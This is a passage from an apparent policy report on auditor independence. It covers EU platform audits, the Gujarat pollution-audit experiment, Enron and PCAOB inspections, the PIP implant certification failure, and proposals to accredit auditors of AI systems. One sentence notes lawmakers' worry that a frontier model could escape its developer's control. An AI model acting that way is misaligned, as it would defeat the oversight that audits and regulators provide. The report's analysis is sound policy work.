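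Nineteen of the 23 services got a negative overall opinion, because one negative conclusion on an individual duty is enough. The pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments. EY gave no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram because of the number of investigations. KPMG reports that BDO gave X a negative overall opinion, also because of the number of investigations, without any negative conclusion on an individual duty. That would not fit the Commission's rules, which require at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion. KPMG's report is inconsistent here, since it also lists Stripchat and Snapchat as the only platforms with no negative conclusions.

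Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. Part of the increase may come from how KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article, so one failure could count several times.

The audits are most informative about duties that anyone can check against records. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to challenge it. Auditors reached negative conclusions on this duty in 43% of the second-round reports, up from 15%. A platform can respond by automating the messages, and the next auditor can count how many went out on time.

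For the duty to reduce systemic risks, 30% of the conclusions were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative. Auditors reached no conclusion on 17%. No service got a negative conclusion on the rules about recommendations, compared with up to a quarter in the first round. But auditors said many platforms still explained too little about how much weight each factor carries. Some auditors had tested recommendations only lightly in the first round, so the lack of negative conclusions is weak evidence that the systems comply.

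The second round also included a limited check on the first. The Commission's regulation requires each audit to assess whether the platform followed the audit rules in the previous year, including the requirement to choose an independent auditor. But 17 of the original 19 services kept the same auditor, so those audit firms were partly judging their own independence. The regulation requires them only to explain how they stayed objective.

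*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports published by 1 December 2026, when the third round was still incomplete. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. This gives auditors an outside standard, which they had lacked for many duties. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected this argument and found that Pornhub had not complied with its duty to protect minors.

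In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to its list of services that must be audited (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*). A service's first audit covers a period that starts four months after the Commission notifies the service, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. The first audit of ChatGPT is therefore due around the end of 2027. It will test whether auditors are willing to give an opinion on how a language model behaves.

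### What the Commission has done with the audits

The Commission can take audits into account when it supervises platforms, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It may well use them privately to decide which companies to question, but it does not appear to have publicly corrected or rejected one. By December 2025 it had not formally said whether auditors may withhold conclusions during an investigation, and Albert argues that this silence let auditors do so unchallenged.

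The Commission's known enforcement relies on its own inquiries. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. It had concluded three, two by accepting binding commitments and one by fining X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. X's advertising archive, for example, lacked essential information and was hard for outsiders to use. Two years after opening the case, the Commission was still investigating X's compliance with its risk duties, the subject of FTI's harshest findings.

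Political pressure may be one reason for the slow pace. Albert describes enforcement as cautious, partly because the Commission expects retaliation from US technology companies and the Trump administration. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the rules (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). The US government has since joined Elon Musk, X's owner, in trying to overturn the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

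Each decision lets the Commission check the auditors' work by comparing its findings with what they reported for the same period. It has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Comparing that decision with the company's first audit would reveal little about the risk duties, because KPMG had withheld its conclusions on them.

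## Do auditors tell the truth about the organisations that pay them?

Auditors often slant their reports in the audited organisation's favour when it chooses and pays them and nobody repeats their work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors reported that about 85% of factories' pollution readings were within the legal limits, while independent checks found that about 56% were. An experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors removed most of that gap. Much less evidence exists about the auditors of algorithms, but auditors in older fields have had the same conflict of interest for decades.

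### The client's hold over the auditor

A company that commissions an audit of its hiring tool picks the auditor, agrees what the contract covers, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The auditor can please such a client without lying, by leaving an awkward question out of the contract, accepting the client's data without testing it, or choosing the more favourable of two defensible readings of a rule.

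An auditor that charges €50,000 a year and expects a favourable report to bring four more years of work could lose €200,000 by writing a damaging one. The rejected applicants who would benefit from the damaging report pay the auditor nothing. Banning fees that depend on the result, as the EU does for platform audits, does not remove this incentive. X replaced its first auditor after a critical report, although nobody has proved why.

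Credit ratings offer some evidence that it matters who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

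Letting companies pay their own auditors is defensible. A contract can give the auditor access to records, staff interviews and software that no outsider would see, and the company pays instead of the taxpayer. An auditor with many clients also risks its reputation, because if the public learns that it passed a bad tool, its approval becomes worth less to every other client. But this risk deters false reports only if somebody is likely to discover them, and readers seldom have any way to check an audit.

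### An experiment with pollution auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the state's audit system in 1996. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

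Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 of 473 plants at random and made four changes there:

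- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year only, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

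The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges repeat auditors' readings at a sample of plants in both groups. The auditors hired by the 240 plants did not know that anyone might do this.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
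| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The readings for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, show how auditors had been cheating. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 73% of these readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it). Back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors invented numbers even for clean plants, because making up a pass cost less than taking a measurement. The practice continued under the reform, with auditors reporting 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

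In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Across the two years, firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reformed system. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore cannot explain the improvement. The firms knew how to report high pollution and did so more often when their income no longer depended on the plant.

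### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The changes in air pollution and in the share of readings within the limit were too small to distinguish from chance.

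A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group influence the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reason to believe the high readings because those plants had records of breaking the rules and their other samples were also bad.

The dirtiest plants cleaned up most because an honest report put them at the greatest risk of being closed or losing power. The board threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits gave the board better information, but a plant slightly over the limit could still reasonably expect to go unpunished.

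Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

The experiment cannot show which change made the auditors' reports more accurate, because random assignment, the central fund, the higher fixed fee and the back-checks all began together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes probably depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can secretly pay its randomly assigned auditor for a good report. Even with back-checks, auditors have a reason to be lenient if plants still choose them, because a reputation for leniency wins business.

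When the bonus for accuracy started a year later, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants, after allowing for the trends in both groups. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks matter on their own. Auditors of ordinary plants reported more accurately after a visit from the back-checkers, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

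The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in each year, and the reform did not clearly change that. Making auditors honest has no direct effect on companies that never file a report, and failure to file is a familiar problem in New York.

### What a good reputation was worth

The same researchers, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, used the back-checks in *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013) to test whether reputation keeps auditors honest. They measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that worked for ordinary plants. Fifteen of the firms reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, although the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The other two showed no significant error. The worst of the 17 was off by 1.5 standard deviations.

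Accurate auditors survived in this market and seem to have earned more. A firm three-quarters of the way up the accuracy ranking received about 12% more per audit than one a quarter of the way up, though with so few firms the difference could be due to chance. Plants that hired the more accurate firm also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders. The researchers think this is because relatively clean plants hired trusted auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

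An auditor's reputation for honesty therefore helped mainly when a plant wanted an honest report, because dirty plants could hire a more lenient auditor. Similarly, an employer with a fair hiring tool might pay extra for a demanding auditor, but applicants would still learn little about the employers that did not.

### What India adopted

The pollution control board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, and introduced them only in January 2015. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the officials can choose them. The board also fixed the auditors' fees.

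It left out the back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a follow-up by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, found that officials were still examining the auditors' reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the readings. No official gave a reason. 3ie suggests a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Without repeat readings, the board lacks the researchers' best measure of whether auditors tell the truth, and the 80% reduction may not apply to its current system.

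India has since written random assignment into national rules. The rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, also bar auditors from checking their own work or having a financial interest in the client. They leave fees to later guidelines. Other passages mention audits that a company itself assigns to an auditor, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply. A supervising agency must monitor the auditors' performance, but the rules do not require a set number of repeat measurements.

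### Financial auditors after Enron

Financial auditing shows what can happen when reputation is the main safeguard. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after concealing large debts. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen also audited WorldCom, a telephone company that admitted in June 2002 to overstating its earnings by $3.8 billion. Large audit firms reviewed each other's work at the time, and Deloitte had given Andersen a favourable review.

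Andersen was one of the best-known names in accounting, and the scandals destroyed the firm within a year. The people deciding how hard to press Enron did not expect such a severe penalty, or did not expect it soon enough. A partner whose career depends on one large client can also have different interests from the firm's.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step down from that role after five years. It did not require companies to change audit firms, although three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had testified in favour of doing so. The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of its board, rather than its managers, must hire the auditor.

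The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the SEC that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. The PCAOB says it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. It does not examine all of a firm's audits or try to find every fault in those it selects.

Inspectors mainly look for audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of 64 Deloitte audits, but points out that the accounts may still be correct. A deficiency shows that the auditor signed without doing enough work, whereas a back-check of a pollution reading shows what the reading should have been.

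The latest results for the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) look remarkably good. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The figures come from *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) and, for PwC, from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

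| Year of inspection | Big Four together | EY | PwC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% | 18% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% | 16% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% | 9% |

Inspectors find problems more often in audits by smaller firms. In 2024, they found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined and in about half of those by eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The rate was even higher for audits of brokerage firms, at 66% in 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)).

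### Better audits or softer inspections?

*PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's policy organisation, describes the falling rates as a sign of meaningful progress. The Columbia post gives reasons to doubt this. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%, not 8%. The post estimates the probability of such a large one-year fall happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000. The fall is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but a change in which audits the inspectors chose could also have lowered the rate.

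The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors, changed at the same time as the results. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's improvement, but it published nothing similar for this one, which was much larger. It also dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that staff had proposed. It describes this as speculation, because the law keeps draft findings and firms' objections secret.

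Another reason for caution is that international audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024, continuing a rise since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The large firms may have improved faster in the United States than abroad, but until the PCAOB explains how, its 2025 figures are poor evidence that American audits have become three times as reliable as in 2023.

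The PCAOB has also been loosening or reorganising other safeguards. In 2026 it proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November the SEC approved an amended version of the quality control standard, to take effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In August the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

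The PCAOB still uses its powers. In November 2026 it moved to revoke the registration of 97 audit firms, its largest mass revocation, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026). But the number of firms removed is weak evidence of how closely inspectors examine the four that audit most of the stock market by value.

### The certified breast implants

Medical devices are a closer parallel to software, because a private certifier examines the product before customers rely on it. Under EU law, the maker of a risky device needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess such products. The maker chooses and pays this body.

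The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with certification from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not inspect the company's business records or have the implants examined. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court later convicted the company's founder of fraud.

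Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, TÜV Rheinland was itself a target of the deception. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply with the rules. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud, because the company had not bought enough approved silicone for the implants it was making.

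The EU tightened its control of certifiers, known as notified bodies, in 2013. Teams from several countries and the European Commission began to take part in assessing them, so a lenient national authority could no longer approve one alone. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also required certifiers to visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and to test samples of its products. The same person generally could not lead a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row. National authorities had to review some of the certifiers' completed assessments, a form of back-check done on paper.

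Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier. The reforms addressed the methods that failed at PIP, and surprise visits with product tests would have made that fraud much harder to hide. But the reforms took effect everywhere at once, with no comparison group, so nobody can measure their effect as precisely as in Gujarat.

### Two hiring companies and their auditors

The hiring-software companies pymetrics and HireVue both paid for audits. Critics objected mainly to how pymetrics labelled its audit, and to how HireVue described its audit and restricted who could read it. They did not accuse either auditor of inventing results.

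Readers could better judge the pymetrics audit because it was published in full, although the company's employees had helped to write it. They could see who had paid, what the auditors had tested and what they had left out. Even an honest report does not protect people from exaggerated claims about its findings if the client controls who reads it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* concluded that the field needs standard methods and disclosure rules. The interviewees for that paper included leaders of pymetrics and of ORCAA, HireVue's auditor, who had a stake in the answer.

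Random assignment would have prevented pymetrics from picking its auditors, but it would not have stopped either company from overselling a result. To prevent overselling, a law could require the auditor to publish the report directly or to approve any summary that the client uses in advertising. The auditor would also need the right to correct the client in public, which an ordinary confidentiality clause may forbid.

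### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The table lists the main remedies, starting with those that have the strongest evidence.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fixed fees and back-checks together | Randomised experiment with 473 plants | Nobody knows which parts are essential |
| Extra pay for accuracy | A jump in reported pollution when the bonus began in Gujarat | Needs back-checks to measure accuracy |
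| Back-checks alone | Tentative results from Gujarat | Back-checkers may collude with auditors |
| Changing auditors regularly | Gujarat had a three-year limit, and false reports were common | The next auditor also wants to keep clients |
| Bans on consulting for audit clients | Adopted after Enron together with many other changes | The audit fee itself can still influence the auditor |
| Liability for bad audits | Individual cases, such as PIP | Someone must first discover the error |

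The failure of the three-year limit in Gujarat shows that rotation is not enough, though reporting might have been even worse without it. A new auditor may look again at things the old one had stopped noticing, but it also has to learn the client's business. For that reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might need to last longer than a year in complicated fields such as finance.

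Banning auditors from consulting removes an obvious temptation. Gujarat's auditors also sold environmental advice, and 44% of the ordinary plants hired a consultant in 2010, paying more on average than an audit cost. But the more accurate auditors seem to have earned more from consulting. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and consulting may affect an auditor differently when the client wants to look clean than when it has something to hide.

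An auditor who fears liability may investigate more carefully but may also say less. Some platform auditors withheld conclusions during the European Commission's investigations, perhaps for this reason. A law could reduce this risk by making auditors liable for skipping required tests as well as for reaching a wrong conclusion.

A regulator that adopts random assignment should therefore set aside money for back-checks from the start. Otherwise it may remove the client's influence without learning whether the auditors became more honest. Even a modest rate of back-checks can be a serious threat to dishonest auditors. If someone repeats a random 20% of each auditor's audits, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

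### Where the comparison with algorithms fails

New York City could try much of the Gujarat system on its audits of hiring tools. Employers would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the city would assign an auditor from an approved list. Researchers found 44 audit reports in about 16 months, so repeating a fifth of them would have meant about nine back-checks. In each back-check, a second auditor could recheck the employer's records, run the same version of the tool and recalculate the results. That would expose invented applicants, missing data and mistakes in arithmetic.

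Back-checking an audit of a CV-scoring tool would be easier in one respect than back-checking a factory's pollution audit. Pollution changes from day to day, so an auditor and a back-checker can get different readings even if both are honest. A saved copy of a scoring tool should usually give the same CV the same score, unless its makers built in some randomness.

But Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre of air. Two competent laboratories can agree on whether a chimney meets that limit, even if people dispute whether it is strict enough. Fairness often has no such limit. Suppose one auditor reports that a hiring tool selects women at 95% of the rate for men, and a back-checker finds that it rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. Both figures can be right, so the disagreement would not show that the first auditor had lied, and the city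 could not fairly cut that auditor's pay.

A regulator could solve part of this problem by choosing the measure in advance and requiring every auditor to use it. Back-checks would then work for that measure, but they would not show whether it was the right one. If the required measure had been how accurately a score predicted costs, an honest auditor and an honest back-checker could both have passed the US health score that predicted costs instead of illness.

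Accurate reports also had consequences in Gujarat because the board was willing to shut down the worst polluters. An honest report of a low impact ratio carries no such threat under New York's law, which sets no pass mark.

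## Who supervises the auditors of AI systems today?

Most auditors of AI systems work without a licence, and no public body routinely inspects their audits the way the PCAOB inspects accounting firms' audits. An employer in New York City or a social media company in the EU can choose an auditor that no authority has approved. Firms that certify how companies manage AI can volunteer for closer supervision, and the EU's AI Act will impose it on the bodies that assess some biometric systems. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed a licence for auditors of the most powerful AI models.

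| What the auditor examines | Who may do it | Who approves the auditor | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools in New York City | Anyone who had no part in making or using the tool and has no financial interest in its vendor or the employer | Nobody but the employer | Nobody but the employer |
| Large online platforms in the EU | A firm that meets the EU's rules on independence and expertise | Nobody but the platform | Nobody but the platform |
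| A company's management of AI | Any firm, with or without accreditation | A national accreditation body, if the firm applies | The accreditation body, though the firm can carry on without accreditation |
| Some biometric systems in the EU, from December 2027 | A "notified body" | A national authority | That authority or the European Commission |

### What people in the field wanted in 2022

*Who Audits the Auditors?* describes the field before most of today's rules applied. It identifies 438 people at 189 organisations who carried out algorithmic audits or did closely related work, and draws on interviews with leaders in the field and 152 survey responses. Of the survey respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit and only three were regulators. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the research institute AI Now, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

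The survey found 95% support for compulsory audits, but only four of 43 auditors linked to the results of their audits. Anyone thinking of hiring one of the other 39 would have had little evidence of how good that auditor was.

Respondents ranked accreditation among the least important of the measures the survey asked about. The paper nevertheless recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors and "potentially" accrediting them. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had never taken part in an audit, so self-interest may not fully explain the low ranking, although accreditation costs auditors money and could shut some of them out. Another possible reason is that the field had not agreed on how to do an audit, so an accreditor would have had little to test auditors against.

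### The chain behind a certificate

Accreditors now have a standard for one kind of AI audit. In July 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that a company uses to control its AI.

Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool wants to show employers that it manages AI responsibly. It can apply for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Several organisations then check one another:

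1. A certifying firm audits the vendor against ISO/IEC 42001. If the vendor passes, it gets a certificate for three years, and the firm returns for a shorter audit each year.
2. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks the certifying firm against ISO/IEC 42006 and a more general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1.
3. Accreditation bodies from other countries send reviewers to check the national body against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011. If it passes, they recognise the accreditation it gives.

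ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifying firms to use auditors who understand AI and to give them enough time. The general standard bars these firms from also selling advice on setting up a management system, a restriction that Gujarat's pollution auditors did not have.

The accreditation body reads the firm's files, interviews its staff and sends an assessor to watch some of its audits. An assessor can tell whether auditors know what to ask and whether they follow up on weak answers. But the auditors know they are being watched, so back-checks like those in Gujarat are a better way to catch someone who works carefully only under observation.

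The vendor pays the certifying firm, and the firm pays the accreditation body, so the accreditation body could in principle have the same conflict of interest as the firm. The EU limits this risk by allowing only one accreditation body per country and generally requiring certifying firms to use their own country's. In the United States, several private accreditation bodies compete for business, and a firm unhappy with one could apply to another.

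An accreditation body can suspend or withdraw a firm's accreditation, but accreditation is voluntary here, so a firm without it can still sell certificates under ISO/IEC 42001. An employer who sees such a certificate would need to check whether the firm that issued it is accredited, and by whom.

A bigger limitation is that the certificate covers the vendor's procedures rather than its tool's decisions. A vendor whose tool selects women at 60% of the rate for men could still earn a certificate if it had assessed the risk of discrimination, put someone in charge of it and followed its own plan. The certifying firm checks the procedures and the accreditation body checks the certifying firm, so it is possible that nobody calculates an impact ratio.

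Some newer services also test the AI itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the company AIUC. It combines an audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai approves of this approach but has a commercial interest in the subject as head of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits.

### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor in the EU

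The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of every high-risk system before it goes on sale. For most of these systems, the assessor is the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, public benefits, credit, policing, border control or the courts | The provider |
| Systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or bodies, infer their emotions, or sort them by sensitive traits | The provider, if it fully applies the relevant EU-approved standards; otherwise a notified body |
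| The same biometric systems for police, migration or asylum authorities | As above, but a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever those rules require, which is often a notified body |

The vendor of a CV-scoring tool can check its own documents and quality controls, sign a declaration that the tool complies, and start selling it. A company that sells software for picking out benefit claimants to investigate can do the same. A regulator may examine either tool later, but nobody outside the company has to examine it before it goes on sale.

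The EU's lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because, according to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers were experienced in product safety, and many high-risk AI systems pose a different kind of risk. A certifier that is good at testing lifts may not know how to test for discrimination. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other systems in the first row without a new Act, unless the European Parliament or national governments object.

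When a notified body does take part, it can see the data the developers used to train and test the system, as well as the paperwork. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can certify a biometric system for at most four years before it has to reassess the system.

The provider chooses and pays the notified body, as manufacturers do for medical devices. But the EU AI Act makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. A provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other when they refuse a certificate. The Digital Services Act has no similar obstacle for platforms that want to change auditors.

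The Act also requires each country to name an authority that approves and monitors notified bodies and can restrict, suspend or withdraw their approval. The country can leave the technical evaluation to its national accreditation body. An applicant has to show that it is competent, that it is independent of the providers it will assess and of their competitors, and that it did not help to design the systems it will assess. If the Commission doubts a notified body's competence and the country does not act, the Commission can withdraw the approval itself.

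On paper, this is the strictest supervision that any auditor of automated decisions faces, but it applies to very little. A company that sells emotion-recognition software can avoid the notified body by following approved standards. The duties for these systems do not start until December 2027, so nobody knows how readily authorities will remove an assessor. Similar rules for medical devices did not prevent the PIP scandal, and the EU tightened them only afterwards.

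### Would accreditation make audits better?

The best argument for accrediting auditors is that an accreditation body could revoke the accreditation. State auditors in New York questioned whether some of the firms that audit hiring tools were independent. Even if those firms were not independent, the city could not withdraw their licences, because it doesn't issue any. It could only pursue the employers that had hired them. An accreditation body could investigate an auditor once and protect all of that auditor's clients.

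Accreditation could also help auditors get access. A company has good reason to keep strangers away from its model and its applicants' records, but less reason to refuse an auditor whose competence and discretion a public body has checked. A law could require companies to give accredited auditors access.

Accreditation costs money and suits organisations used to paperwork, so large accounting firms would probably find it easy. *Gender Shades*, a paper by two researchers, and an examination of COMPAS by journalists are among the most influential audits in the field, and the people who produced them had no accreditation. If a law reserved access to data, or protection from lawsuits, for accredited auditors, people like them could be worse off than they are now.

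Accreditors also need to know what a good audit looks like. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build tests of AI that measure what assessors want to measure. An accreditor could confirm that an auditor has a written method and trained staff without learning whether the method works. A detailed standard could even discourage auditors from adopting a better method.

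Evidence from Gujarat suggests that formal approval does little to keep auditors honest. Pollution auditors there needed certification and could lose it, but false reports were still common. Certification only established that auditors were able to take a measurement, so they could still report one they hadn't taken.

These arguments are easier to reconcile if the law treats commissioned audits differently from unsolicited ones. An audit that a company uses to meet a legal duty should probably come from an accredited auditor whose work others sometimes repeat. A journalist who buys access to a hiring tool and publishes the results doesn't need accreditation, because readers can judge the published evidence and the company can reply.

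### Proposals for an auditor of auditors

In 2022, Raji and colleagues proposed a national audit oversight board, modeled partly on the PCAOB. It would set standards for auditors of algorithms, accredit them and help them get access to the systems they want to examine. Helping with access would make the board quite different from an ordinary accreditation body, which supervises firms that already have clients. For example, a university researcher whom a vendor had turned away could ask the board for help.

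In the United States such a board would need a law, a budget and people willing to confront large companies. Even then, a later government could weaken it, as the recent changes at the PCAOB show.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of those who audit the companies building the most capable AI. The government would have the final say over its standards, but the body would work outside the civil service so that it could keep up with the technology. They also suggest several grades of accreditation and separate endorsements for specialities, since someone who can test a model's hacking ability may know little about company governance.

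They propose several safeguards to keep auditors independent:

- Auditors and companies would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- All auditors would work on standard terms. If every auditor has to ask for the same access and the same right to report, a company gains less by looking for one that asks for little.
- People who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait before working on the other side.
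- Researchers and policymakers would look urgently for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

They also want companies, insurers, investors and charities to fund independent checks of audit quality, and to publish the results. These checks could start before any legislature acts. But if AI companies provided most of the money, the people checking the auditors would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

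Another proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, defines four levels of assurance to show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is technically possible yet. For now, a leading AI company could mislead even an honest, fully accredited auditor.

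The proposal has more than 40 authors, and some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These authors know the practical problems well, but their employers could gain from a rule requiring more audits.

### American rules for the most capable models

US lawmakers have recently paid more attention to the most capable models, often called frontier models, than to software that judges applicants or claimants. They worry mainly that such a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control.

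California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Illinois's SB 315 does require audits. Two bills in Congress would create a federal licence for some auditors, while the White House has relied on a voluntary agreement.

| Proposal or agreement | Who may audit | Who approves the auditor | Who can remove the auditor |
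|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Great American AI Act (June 2026) | A licensed organisation independent of the AI industry | A federal official issues the licence; the developer picks a licence holder | The same official |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (July 2026) | An outside auditor with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer | The developer | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment (July 2026) | A licensed organisation | A federal official issues the licence; the developer picks a licence holder | The same official |
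| White House accord (September 2026) | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no definition | The developer | The developer |

### A licence that officials would have to revoke

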